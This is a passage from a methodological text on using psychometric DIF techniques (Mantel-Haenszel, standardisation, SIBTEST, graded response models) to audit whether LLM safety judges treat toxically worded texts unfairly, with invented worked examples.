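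Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, came closer to studying harm. They analysed how 81 models responded to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark that tries to elicit harmful or copyrighted output. Open-weight models scored much lower on average than closed ones (0.51 against 0.78), but no prompt showed DIF between the two groups, so the gap looks like impact. In contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability differed on 13 prompts.

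Matching models separately for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text removed almost all of these flags, leaving only one under Mantel-Haenszel. A plausible reason is that the overall score mixes different properties. Whether a model reproduces copyrighted text depends largely on what it has memorised, so two models with the same overall score may not be equally likely to refuse a dangerous request.

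An audit of toxic wording could make the same mistake by matching texts on a single harm score that covers both fraud and hate. If the rude texts are mostly hateful and the polite ones mostly fraudulent, a judge that is stricter about hate than about fraud will appear to react to rudeness. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that narrower matching can also hide real differences between developers, because their narrower scores come from the same prompts that they test for DIF.

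Treating the judges as the test takers would not fix this design. Suppose 20 judges classify texts with known labels, and a correct verdict counts as a pass. The texts are then the items, and toxic wording may make some of them harder, but DIF compares groups of test takers, not kinds of item. It could find a text that one developer's judges misread more often than equally accurate judges from other developers do, but not a mistake that all 20 make.

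### Differential algorithmic functioning

Many audits examine one judge that gives one verdict per text. These audits have no other items from which to estimate harm, so they need a measure of it from another source. *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2023) adapts DIF to this situation. Its framework, differential algorithmic functioning (DAF), needs three variables.

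| Variable | In the framework | In an audit of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| D | The algorithm's decision | The verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass |
| W | A "fair" variable, which is a legitimate basis for the decision | Underlying harm, for example from human ratings |
| G | A protected variable, such as race or gender | Wording, 1 for toxic and 0 for plain |

The algorithm is free of DAF if, at every value of W,

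P(D = 1 | W, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | W, G = 0).

This is the equation for measurement invariance with an observed W in place of the latent θ. Statistics can't determine which variables belong in W, and Suk and Han leave that choice to subject-matter knowledge. W can include several variables, so an auditor can match texts on the category of harm as well as its severity.

DAF, like DIF, can be uniform or nonuniform. One way to test for both forms is to fit the model

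log-odds of a flag = α₀ + α₁W + α₂G + α₃WG.

Toxic wording multiplies the odds of a flag by exp(α₂ + α₃W). DAF is absent if α₂ and α₃ are both zero, and uniform if only α₃ is zero.

The hypothetical judges in the first section's table of flag rates both have α₀ = 0, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 1. The uniform judge has α₃ = 0, so toxic wording multiplies its odds of a flag by 2.7 at every level of harm. The nonuniform judge has α₃ = −0.5, so toxic wording multiplies its odds by 7.4 when harm is −2 and by 2.7 when harm is 0, but has no effect when harm is 2.

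Suk and Han demonstrated the method on an algorithm that recommends which children should repeat a year of school. They trained it on the records of 11,532 American kindergarteners and combined six test scores into a single W. The algorithm estimates a probability for each child, and a threshold converts this into a decision. They detected nonuniform DAF by gender, race and ethnicity at thresholds of 0.40 or less, but none at higher thresholds. They concluded that raising the threshold could remove DAF from the algorithm.

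That conclusion is a little too favorable, because a higher threshold holds back fewer children and so leaves less data to detect a difference. But the threshold clearly matters. A judge that scores harm from 1 to 10 may treat rude texts differently when the filter blocks everything above 4 but not when it blocks everything above 8, so an auditor should test the threshold the filter uses.

*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) extends the framework to several protected variables. DAF is "interactive" if the effect of one variable depends on another. The paper's example is a school algorithm that looks fair by race and by gender separately but disadvantages black girls. Similarly, a judge could pass harmless texts that contain swearing or mention a religion, but flag harmless texts that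 do both.

### Equalised odds and graded harm

Suppose that harm is a simple yes/no property and that a known label Y records it. The label can then serve as W, and the condition for no DAF becomes

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires the judge to catch the same share of harmful texts in both groups (y = 1) and to wrongly flag the same share of harmless texts in both (y = 0). Machine-learning researchers call this separation, or equalised odds. So for a known yes/no property, absence of DIF is the same condition as separation, and Suk and Han point out that their tests can check for it if Y replaces W.

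The equivalence no longer holds when harm is graded and the label records only whether a text is above or below a cut-off. Suppose a judge's flag rate depends only on harm, measured from 1 to 4. The label is "harmless" for scores of 1 and 2 and "harmful" for scores of 3 and 4.

| Harm score | Judge's flag rate, any wording | Plainly worded texts | Toxically worded texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (harmless) | 5% | 80 | 20 |
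| 2 (harmless) | 30% | 20 | 80 |
| 3 (harmful) | 70% | 80 | 20 |
| 4 (harmful) | 95% | 20 | 80 |

This judge has no DIF. Yet it flags 10% of harmless texts with plain wording and 25% of those with toxic wording. For harmful texts, the rates are 75% with plain wording and 90% with toxic wording. The odds ratio is 3 on both sides of the cut-off, so an auditor who had only the yes/no label would report a clear case of uniform DIF. The auditor could not see from the label that toxically worded texts are more harmful on average within each category. This could partly explain GPT-4o's extra false flags on benign comments with offensive terms, described in the previous section.

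*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) showed that this conflict is general. When a test measures everyone in the same way and two groups differ in average ability but not in spread, sensitivity (the share of suitable candidates who pass) is higher in the abler group, and specificity (the share of unsuitable candidates who fail) is lower. The paper describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes when an analyst merges subgroups. Here the subgroups are different levels of ability, which a cut-off lumps together.

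Their proof assumed normally distributed ability and a linear relation between ability and score. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected some errors in it and removed most of the assumptions. The chance of passing need only rise with ability, and the groups' distributions need only share a shape from a broad family that includes the normal and the uniform. (For some shapes, such as the exponential, the sensitivities can be equal.)

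Heesen and Romeijn also distinguish the result from a better-known one in machine learning. If a classifier has equal sensitivity and specificity in two groups, but the groups contain different shares of positive cases, its precision must differ between them. The problem with graded harm can arise even when those shares are equal, as in the example above, where half of the texts in each group are harmful.

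Forcing such a judge to satisfy equalised odds would introduce the bias that the audit is meant to find. To lower its false-flag rate for toxically worded texts from 25% to 10%, while still flagging 5% of those with a score of 1, the judge would have to flag only about 11% of those with a score of 2, but it would still flag 30% of equally harmful polite texts. Matching on the four-point score avoids this problem, although texts with the same score may still differ in harm.

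### Measurement bias in trained models

DIF and equalised odds describe how a judge behaves but don't explain why. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) addresses both questions for models that assess traits such as personality. It defines machine-learning measurement bias as differential functioning of a trained model between subgroups. This bias can appear as different predicted scores for people with the same true level of the trait, which corresponds to DIF, or as a difference in predictive accuracy. The second sign matters for judges too, because a judge might score polite texts to within a point of their true harm and rude ones only to within three points, with no shift in the average.

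The framework traces the bias to data or to training. Data bias includes a "ground truth" that is not equivalent across groups, as when human raters give rude texts higher harm scores than they deserve. Training bias arises when the algorithm uses or weights features differently between groups. The distinction matters to an auditor because if the training labels are at fault and the audit relies on the same raters to measure harm, the judge will agree with them and appear unbiased.

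*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges with Matched-Pair Red-Team* (Assuncao, July 2026) proposes applying DIF directly to LLM graders to detect whether they undervalue schoolwork written in African American Vernacular English or by people learning English. The grader scores every answer without access to the writer's group. The auditor then adds the group labels, matches answers on human ratings of competence and sorts any disadvantage into three classes by size. A separate test uses pairs of answers that show equal competence in different registers. Under the proposal, synthetic evidence alone is not enough to certify a grader as fair.

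The procedure would need two changes before it could test for bias against toxic wording. It checks only for harm to the disadvantaged group, but a safety judge can be too harsh or too lenient on rude texts, and one that was too lenient would pass. Hiding the group label would also achieve little, because the swearing is in the text that the judge has to read.

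## Matching texts on harm and comparing flag rates

The simplest DIF check for a judge groups equally harmful texts, then compares how often the judge flags the toxically worded and plainly worded texts in each group. For yes/no verdicts, the standard tool is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test questions.

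In an invented set of 900 texts, half have plain wording and half have toxic wording. People have sorted the texts into three bands of harm, and one judge has given a verdict on each. For now, we assume the bands are accurate.

| Harm | Plain texts flagged | Toxic texts flagged | Difference | Odds ratio, toxic to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 points | 3.86 |
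| Medium | 75 of 150 (50%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 20 points | 2.33 |
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 10 points | 2.25 |
| All texts | 175 of 450 (38.9%) | 315 of 450 (70.0%) | 31.1 points | 3.67 |

The bottom row overstates how much wording affects the judge, because toxic texts are more common in the high band and plain texts in the low one.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Each band (or stratum) gives a 2×2 table of wording against verdict. This is the table for low harm:

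| Low harm | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | A = 20 | B = 180 |
| Toxic wording | C = 30 | D = 70 |

Within one band, the toxic-to-plain odds ratio is BC/AD. To pool the bands, the procedure divides both products by T, the number of texts in the band, and adds them up before taking the ratio:

pooled odds ratio = Σ(BC/T) / Σ(AD/T).

| Harm | BC/T | AD/T |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 × 30 / 300 = 18.00 | 20 × 70 / 300 = 4.67 |
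| Medium | 75 × 105 / 300 = 26.25 | 75 × 45 / 300 = 11.25 |
| High | 20 × 180 / 300 = 12.00 | 80 × 20 / 300 = 5.33 |
| Sum | 56.25 | 21.25 |

The pooled odds ratio is 56.25 / 21.25 = 2.65, so at the same level of harm, the odds of a flag are about 2.65 times as high for toxic wording.

A chi-square test shows whether chance could explain this. If wording made no difference, toxic texts would receive flags in proportion to their number in each band. They make up a third of the low band, which has 50 flags, so they would receive 16.7 of those. The expected numbers for the other bands are 90 and 173.3, which makes 280 in total, but the judge flagged 315. The variance of the count in each band is

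(plain texts × toxic texts × flags × passes) / (T²(T − 1)),

and the three variances add up to 35.1. The test statistic is (|315 − 280| − 0.5)² / 35.1, or about 34. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) reports the size of the effect on its delta scale. Delta is −2.35 times the natural logarithm of the inverted odds ratio, which divides the reference group's odds by the focal group's. Here that ratio is 21.25 / 56.25 = 0.378, its logarithm is −0.97, and delta is +2.29. On a school test, a positive delta means that the question is easier for the focal group. For a judge, "success" means getting flagged, so a positive delta means that the judge is harsher on toxic wording.

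ETS then sorts items into three categories. Linacre and Wright (1989) criticise the procedure in *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, but they also give the category limits in log-odds units, which convert as follows.

| Category | Minimum size of delta | Equivalent odds ratio | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | – | – | Everything that is neither B nor C |
| B, slight to moderate | 1.0 | 1.53 | Significantly different from 0 |
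| C, moderate to large | 1.5 | 1.89 | Significantly larger than 1.0 |

The judge falls in category C because its delta is above 1.5 and, with a standard error of about 0.4, significantly above 1.0.

These limits suit exams better than filters. One slightly unfair question has little effect on a score from 40 questions, but a single verdict may decide whether a message gets through. An odds ratio just under 1.53 falls in category A, yet it can raise a flag rate from 50% to 60%. A larger odds ratio can also correspond to a smaller difference. At an odds ratio of 2.65, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless polite texts would flag only about 5% of equally harmless rude ones. An auditor should therefore report the difference in flag rates alongside the odds ratio.

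### Standardisation

Standardisation, the other procedure in Dorans and Holland's account of practice at ETS, gives that difference. It takes the gap in flag rates within each band and averages the gaps, usually weighting each by the number of focal-group members in the band. With 100, 150 and 200 toxic texts in the three bands, the standardised gap is

(100 × 20 + 150 × 20 + 200 × 10) / 450 = 15.6 percentage points.

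The same figure comes from calculating how many toxic texts the judge would have flagged at the plain texts' rate in each band. It would have flagged 10% of the 100 in the low band, 50% of the 150 in the medium band and 80% of the 200 in the high band, for a total of 245, or 54.4%. The plain texts' overall rate is 38.9%, so 15.6 points of the raw gap are impact, which comes from the greater harm of the toxic texts. The other 15.6 points, from 54.4% to the actual 70%, are DIF, which comes from the judge treating toxic and plain texts in the same band differently.

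The weights depend on the purpose of the audit. Weighting the bands by their toxic texts gives the number of extra flags those texts received, which is 70. Weighting by plain texts estimates how much the flag rate would rise if somebody rewrote those texts rudely without changing their harm. That rise is 17.8 points, because plain texts are more common in the low band, where the gap is larger. Neither figure applies to a platform with a different mixture of harm.

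### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can use a finer measure of harm than three bands, and it can test whether the effect of wording changes with harm. In Suk and Han's model, α₂ is the effect of wording (uniform DIF) and α₃ is its interaction with harm (nonuniform DIF). Fitting this model to the 900 texts without the interaction, with low, medium and high harm coded as −1, 0 and 1, gives α₂ = 0.97. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.6, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel figure.

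Adding the interaction gives α₂ = 0.95 and α₃ = −0.29. In this model, toxic wording multiplies the odds of a flag by 3.4 at low harm, 2.6 at medium harm and 1.9 at high harm. But the standard error of α₃ is 0.24, so an auditor would need more texts to tell whether the DIF is nonuniform.

Setting a higher threshold for rude texts could correct the shift caused by uniform DIF. If α₃ is negative, the judge is also worse at separating harmful rude texts from harmless rude ones, and changing the threshold can't restore the lost information.

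The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss nonuniform DIF completely when the effect changes direction. For example, a judge might treat swearing as a sign of danger in harmless texts but as venting in harmful ones. Suppose it flags 10% of plain and 30% of toxic texts at low harm, and 90% of plain and 70% of toxic texts at high harm. With 100 texts in each of the four groups, the pooled odds ratio is exactly 1 and the standardised gap is 0. The logistic model would find a large negative interaction between toxic wording and harm.

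### Purifying the matching score

So far the measure of harm has come from human ratings, but in the design that treats judges as items, it comes from the judges themselves. For example, eight judges might each rate every text, and the matching score would be the number of flags, from 0 to 8. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, a paper on detecting DIF, points out that using such a score assumes that the sum is a valid substitute for the latent variable and that DIF in some items cancels out DIF in others.

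If two of the eight judges overreact to swearing, the cancellation fails. Those two give rude texts extra flags, so a rude text with five flags tends to be less harmful than a polite text with five flags. A fair judge will flag the rude one less often, and the analysis will make the fair judge look lenient towards rude texts.

Purification tries to remove this contamination in rounds:

1. Calculate the matching score from all the judges and test each judge for DIF.
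2. Drop the judges with DIF from the score.
3. Recalculate the score and test every judge again, including the dropped ones.
4. Repeat until the list of judges with DIF stops changing.

When testing a judge, the analyst normally includes that judge's own verdict in the matching score. Although this seems circular, Holland and Thayer had a good mathematical reason for it, related to measurement error.

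Purification works if most judges are sound and the faulty ones stand out, but it has nothing to remove when every judge shares the same bias. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* simulated a similar problem with questionnaires. No item had DIF, but one group was more inclined to choose the ends of the rating scale. On a ten-item test, ordinal logistic regression wrongly flagged about 5% of items when the groups had the same style, 19% when they differed moderately and 31% when they differed a lot. The error rates were higher on a 20-item test because the total score had absorbed more of the difference in style. Adding judges to a panel would likewise not help if the new ones had the same bias.

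### How a fair judge comes to look biased

Even an unbiased matching variable can produce false DIF if it contains random error. This is the main risk in an audit of toxic wording, because toxic texts are usually more harmful on average.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones, whatever their wording. It judges 1,000 plain texts, 200 of them harmful, and 1,000 toxic texts, 800 of them harmful. Human raters label each text and get a random 10% of the labels wrong in every category. The auditor sees only these labels.

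| | Plain wording | Toxic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmless | 720 harmless, 20 harmful | 180 harmless, 80 harmful |
| Flagged by the judge | 90 of 740 (12%) | 90 of 260 (35%) |
| Labelled harmful | 80 harmless, 180 harmful | 20 harmless, 720 harmful |
| Flagged by the judge | 170 of 260 (65%) | 650 of 740 (88%) |

The odds ratio is 3.8 for both labels, so this fair judge looks worse than the biased judge with an odds ratio of 2.65. The raters treated the two kinds of text alike, but their "harmless" label is wrong for 3% of the plain texts that carry it and 31% of the toxic ones. The judge correctly flags most of these mislabelled texts, but the flags count as evidence of bias in the audit.

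A more accurate judge looks even more biased. With the same texts and labels, the odds ratio is 1.6 for a judge that is right 70% of the time and 16 for a perfect judge, which flags every harmful text and no harmless one.

This is a familiar problem in testing. DeMars (2010), in *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact*, explains that groups matched on an observed score may not be well matched on true proficiency. Li, Brooks and Johanson, in *Item Discrimination and Type I Error*, studied how often the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and logistic regression raise false alarms when the groups' average abilities differ. They started from an earlier finding by DeMars that the false alarm rate is most inflated with large samples and highly discriminating items, which separate strong candidates sharply from weak ones. Both conditions can easily arise with LLM judges, since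 large numbers of verdicts are cheap to collect and a good judge discriminates sharply. Li and colleagues offer their results as a guide to adjusting the significance level, which reduces false alarms but doesn't correct the odds ratio.

A regression model does not solve the problem either. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, showed that when a control variable is measured with error, a predictor with no effect of its own can appear significant. In the logistic model, harm is the control variable and wording is the predictor.

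Wide bands also create false DIF, as the yes/no label did in the previous section. Merging the low and medium bands of the 900 texts raises the pooled odds ratio from 2.65 to 2.95, and merging all three raises it to 3.67. Linacre and Wright give an example in which two strata each have an odds ratio of 4, but merging them produces an odds ratio of 5. They object that the analyst's arbitrary choice of intervals affects the answer. Narrower bands reduce this problem, but they don't correct wrong ratings.

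DeMars discusses another source of false DIF, a response curve that does not fall to zero. On a multiple-choice test, weak candidates sometimes guess correctly. Similarly, a judge might flag 5% of even the most harmless texts about weapons. The standard logistic model assumes the curve does fall to zero, so it fits such data poorly. When groups differ in average harm, this poor fit can look like an effect of wording.

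Error in the matching score causes no trouble if the items fit the Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally well and differ only in difficulty. The total score then contains all the information about ability that the responses can provide, so among candidates with the same total, the chance of having passed a particular item doesn't depend on ability. This holds only if the total includes the item under study, which is why Holland and Thayer keep it in. In simulations by Barth Riley with methods commonly used alongside the Rasch model, the Mantel-Haenszel false alarm rate generally stayed within 5% despite large differences between the groups.

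A panel of judges is unlikely to meet the condition, because some judges separate harmful from harmless texts much better than others. Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel*, trace the false alarms to the combination of unequal discrimination and a difference between groups. They recommend robust methods that look for items whose DIF statistics are outliers among all the items, instead of comparing each statistic with zero. In a panel, these methods would identify a judge that reacts unusually strongly to wording, but they would not help with a single judge when texts are matched on human ratings.

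Millsap and Meredith (1992) conclude in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that studies using only observed measures usually cannot establish either bias or its absence. The error can hide bias as well as create the appearance of it. If a judge is lenient towards rude texts, false DIF in the opposite direction may cancel the leniency and make the judge look fair.

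### SIBTEST's regression correction

*A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items* (Shealy and Stout, 1991) proposed a correction for the error in the matching score. The procedure later became known as SIBTEST, the name Shealy and Stout use in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences* (1993).

They explain bias with two latent variables. The target ability is what the test should measure, and a "nuisance determinant" is anything else that affects the answers, such as command of English in a maths test. Bias requires both that groups with equal target ability differ in the nuisance determinant and that the item depend on it. In an audit of toxic wording, the auditor guarantees the first condition by grouping texts by the nuisance determinant itself, so the only open question is whether the item depends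 on it.

SIBTEST splits the items into those under study and a valid subtest, which should measure only the target ability. Without the correction, it works much like standardisation. It compares the groups' average results on the studied items at each valid-subtest score and takes a weighted average of the differences. With the correction, it compares the groups at the same estimated true score instead.

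Suppose ten people vote on whether a text is harmful, which gives it a score from 0 to 10. Plain texts average 3 and toxic texts average 7. In both groups the score has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance reflects true differences between texts. A judge flags a text with a probability of 10% per point of true harm, regardless of wording.

1. Estimate the true harm behind each observed score. An extreme score is partly luck, so the estimate moves it towards the average of the text's own group: true harm = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average). For a plain text with a score of 5, this gives 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. For a toxic text with the same score, it gives 7 − 0.8 × 2 = 5.4.
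2. Find the midpoint of the two estimates, which is 5.0.
3. Estimate how fast the judge's flag rate rises with true harm. Plain texts scored 4 and 6 have an estimated true harm of 3.8 and 5.4, and the judge flags 38% and 54% of them. That is 16 percentage points over 1.6 units of harm, or 10 points per unit. Toxic texts give the same slope.
4. Move both flag rates to the midpoint. Among texts with a score of 5, the judge flags 46% of the plain ones and 54% of the toxic ones. The correction adds 10 × 0.4 = 4 points to the first rate and subtracts 4 from the second. Both become 50%, and the false gap of 8 points disappears.

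SIBTEST repeats this at every score, averages the corrected gaps, and tests the average by dividing it by its standard error. If the judge had really been harsher on toxic wording, with a gap of 20 points at a score of 5 and the same slopes, 12 points would have remained after the correction.

Shealy and Stout tested SIBTEST in 84 simulated conditions with 100 runs each. When no item was biased but the groups' average abilities differed by one standard deviation, SIBTEST falsely detected bias in 1% to 16% of runs, against a target of 5%. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure did about as well in the conditions where they ran both, with rates from 2% to 15%. SIBTEST was somewhat better at detecting real bias in a single item. Shealy and Stout recommended using both procedures.

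Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997), in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, found a clearer advantage for SIBTEST methods with items that have more than two possible scores. When the groups differed by one standard deviation and the item was highly discriminating, these methods controlled false alarms much better than the alternatives, particularly on short tests. Auditing an accurate judge against a handful of human ratings is much like this, although graded harm scores raise further problems.

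SIBTEST can also test several items together. In the simulations, it detected bias spread over three items in more than half of the runs in every condition, although each item depended only weakly on the nuisance determinant. An auditor could use this to test a group of rubric questions when swearing affects each one too little to detect separately.

### What the correction assumes

The correction requires a valid subtest, which statistics can't supply. Shealy and Stout call the problem of identifying one "extremely difficult to frame philosophically" and leave it to expert opinion or outside data. For an LLM judge, this means finding raters or questions whose answers depend on harm and not on wording.

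The procedure also assumes that true scores rise with observed scores in a straight line. A later version uses two line segments instead, which reduces false alarms when the groups clearly differ. The original also needs a matching score that counts correct answers, or votes in this case. *Evaluation of the CATSIB DIF Procedure in a Pretest Setting* describes a variant for computerised adaptive tests that matches people on estimated ability and has its own version of the correction. A similar variant could work when a statistical model estimates harm from ratings by different sets of people.

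Some details of Shealy and Stout's procedure suit long exams better than content moderation. It discards the lowest and highest possible scores, because these measure ability poorly, and extreme scores with fewer than about 30 people in either group. In most collections of online comments, a large share of the harmless texts would score zero. The procedure would therefore exclude comments that no rater had called toxic, among which Yue and Vance found a strong effect of the word "you".

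Shealy and Stout's formula for reliability is also a problem when there are few raters. It estimates the error variance by adding up p(1 − p) over the items, where p is the share of people who pass each one. Part of this sum is real variation between people, so the formula underestimates reliability. With n interchangeable items, it multiplies the true reliability by (n − 1)/n. The reduction is slight for the tests of 25 and 40 items in their study, but a true reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.72 with ten raters and 0.6 with four. With a value of 0.72, the correction in the example overshoots, and the fair judge appears to flag toxic texts about 4 points less often than plain ones. Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability coefficient that adjusts for the number of items, avoids this.

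Since reliability is uncertain, it makes sense to try several values. When both groups have the same reliability r and the relations are straight lines, the false gap is

s × d × (1 − r) / r,

where s is the rise in the flag rate per point of observed harm and d is the difference between the groups' average scores. In the example, s is 8 percentage points and d is 4, so a reliability of 0.8 produces the false gap of 8 points. To explain a gap of 20 points entirely, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.62. An auditor with good evidence that the ratings are more reliable than that could conclude that random error does not account for the whole gap.

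No value of r corrects for raters who systematically overrate the harm of toxic texts. The method assumes that errors average zero within each group, so it would treat the inflated average for toxic texts as real harm.

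## Testing invariance in graded harm scores

Many judges score harm from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. When several judges score each text, or one judge answers several questions about it, an auditor can fit a single model that estimates the harm of every text and tests each judge for DIF at the same time. The auditor then doesn't need to match texts on an observed score, whose random errors made a fair judge look biased in the previous section. The model treats every score as an imperfect measure of harm and allows toxically worded texts to be more harmful on average. It needs an anchor, meaning at least one judge or question that wording does not affect.

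### The graded response model

The usual model for ordered scores is the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969. It is the model given earlier for prompt variants, with a judge in place of the prompt and harm in place of quality:

P(Y ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* explains the symbols with a derivation in which each text produces an impression equal to its true θ plus random noise. The thresholds βₖ divide the range of impressions into scores. A five-point scale has four thresholds, β₂ to β₅, and an impression between β₃ and β₄ gives a score of 3. The discrimination α is larger when there is less noise.

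Harm has no natural unit, so analysts usually set its average among the plain texts to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Suppose that on this scale a judge has α = 2 and thresholds of −1, 0, 1 and 2. A plain text with θ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 3 and a 27% chance of scoring at least 4. Its chance of scoring exactly 3 is the difference, 46%.

Toxic wording could lower all four thresholds by 0.5, so that a rude text needs less harm to get the same score (uniform DIF), or it could halve α from 2 to 1 (nonuniform DIF). The table gives the average score in each case, with the share of texts scoring 4 or 5 in brackets.

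| Underlying harm (θ) | Plain wording | Toxic wording, lower thresholds | Toxic wording, lower discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (low) | 1.3 (1%) | 1.6 (2%) | 1.7 (8%) |
| 0.5 (middling) | 3.0 (27%) | 3.5 (50%) | 3.0 (38%) |
| 2.5 (high) | 4.7 (95%) | 4.9 (98%) | 4.3 (82%) |

Lower thresholds raise the scores of rude texts at every level of harm. Lower discrimination raises the scores of mildly harmful rude texts and reduces those of severely harmful ones, because noise has more influence on the scores. A filter that blocks scores of 4 and 5 would then stop more of the harmless rude texts and let through more of the harmful ones. At middling harm, rude and polite texts have the same average score, but the filter blocks 38% of the rude texts and 27% of the polite ones.

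A single threshold can also move. A judge might score texts with swearing as usual, except that it never gives them a 1. That would raise the average harm score of a chatbot that swears often without affecting the filter.

### Likelihood-ratio tests

To test a judge for DIF, an analyst can compare two versions of the model. D’Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, describe a compact model, in which every item has the same parameters in both groups, and an augmented model, which frees the parameters of one item. Here the items are judges. The augmented model always fits at least as well, and the test statistic measures the improvement:

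G² = 2 × (ln L of the augmented model − ln L of the compact model).

L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed scores under the fitted model. If the judge has no DIF, G² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Both models should let the average and spread of harm differ between plain and toxic texts. Otherwise the test may flag impact as DIF.

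In an invented example, six judges score 2,000 texts from 1 to 5, and the analyst tests one of them.

| What can differ for toxic texts | Extra parameters | ln L |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −11,482.6 |
| All thresholds, by the same amount | 1 | −11,471.8 |
| Each threshold separately | 4 | −11,470.9 |
| Each threshold and the discrimination | 5 | −11,470.1 |

The overall test compares the first and last rows. G² is 25.0 with 5 degrees of freedom, well above the 5% critical value of 11.1, so the judge has DIF. The other rows show what kind of DIF it is. Freeing the discrimination improves G² by only 1.6 (critical value 3.8), so there is no good evidence of nonuniform DIF. Freeing the thresholds separately instead of together improves it by 1.8 (critical value 7.8), so a common shift is an adequate description. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale* also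 ran an overall test before testing for the kind of DIF when it checked a depression questionnaire for differences between men and women, and then considered whether significant differences were large enough to matter clinically.

An auditor needs that last step even more, because with 20,000 texts a shift about a third as large would be equally significant.

Ordinal logistic regression is a faster alternative that extends the logistic model of the previous section to several score levels, but it estimates harm once and then treats the estimates as known. D'Urso and colleagues found that it produced too many false positives when statistical significance was the only criterion.

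### The invariance ladder

Factor analysis, another branch of psychometrics, tests all the items together. In its simplest form, it models each judge's score as

score = ν + λθ + error.

The intercept ν is the judge's average score when θ is 0, and the loading λ is how many points the score rises per unit of harm. The analyst starts with a model in which these values can differ between groups, then makes more of them equal at each step and checks whether the fit gets much worse. For scores with only a few levels, thresholds replace the intercept. With suitable constraints, the model with thresholds is equivalent to a version of the graded response model, so the two traditions differ mainly in how they test it.

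| Level of invariance | What is equal for plain and toxic texts | What an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores reflect which property | No amounts yet, only the structure of the scores |
| Metric (weak) | Loadings as well | The spread of harm and its relation to other variables |
| Scalar (strong) | Intercepts or thresholds as well | The average harm of the two groups |
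| Strict | Error variances as well | How often scores cross a cut-off at equal harm |

Configural invariance fails when the scores measure different things in the two groups. Suppose five judges rate every text. Among plain texts, all five scores rise and fall together, so a single factor explains them. Among toxic texts, three scores follow the harm and two follow the amount of swearing. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, this failure rules out any comparison of scale scores between groups. DIF tests generally assume configural invariance, so an auditor should check it first. The check needs at least four scores per text, because a single factor can usually reproduce the correlations among three.

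A single clean factor can still be misleading when one judge answers all the questions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLMs that score essays, describes the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. If a judge forms a bad impression of a rude text and therefore gives it higher scores for threats, incitement and contempt, the factor underlying those scores partly reflects that impression. Using a separate judge for each question, or at least a separate prompt, reduces this risk.

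If metric invariance holds, a one-unit increase in harm means the same for plain and toxic texts, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains for surveys of human values. Without it, a judge's score might rise by one point per unit of harm for plain texts but by only half a point for toxic ones. With metric invariance, an auditor could test whether more harmful texts attract more user complaints, and whether the relation is equally strong for plain and toxic texts. Average harm would still not be comparable between the two groups, because a judge might add a fixed number of points for toxic wording.

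Scalar invariance rules out a fixed addition to the harm scores of toxic texts. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning*, a survey study, describes a scalar failure as a norm specific to one group that leads its members to give systematically higher or lower ratings. A judge would fail similarly if it added, for example, 0.7 points to the scores of toxic texts at every level of harm. If scalar invariance holds, a difference in estimated average harm between toxic and non-toxic texts is evidence of a real difference.

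The strict level also requires equal random error. D'Urso and colleagues note that many researchers skip this test because comparisons of averages do not need it, and *Testing measurement and structural invariance in latent mediation models* adds that strict invariance often fails in practice. The test matters, however, when scores are used in a content filter. Suppose equally mild texts average 2.5 whatever their wording, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for plainly worded texts and 1 point for toxically worded ones. A filter that blocks scores of 4 or more would stop 0.1% of the plainly worded texts and 6.7% of the toxically worded ones. In the graded response model, this extra noise appears as a lower α, so a DIF test can detect it as nonuniform DIF.

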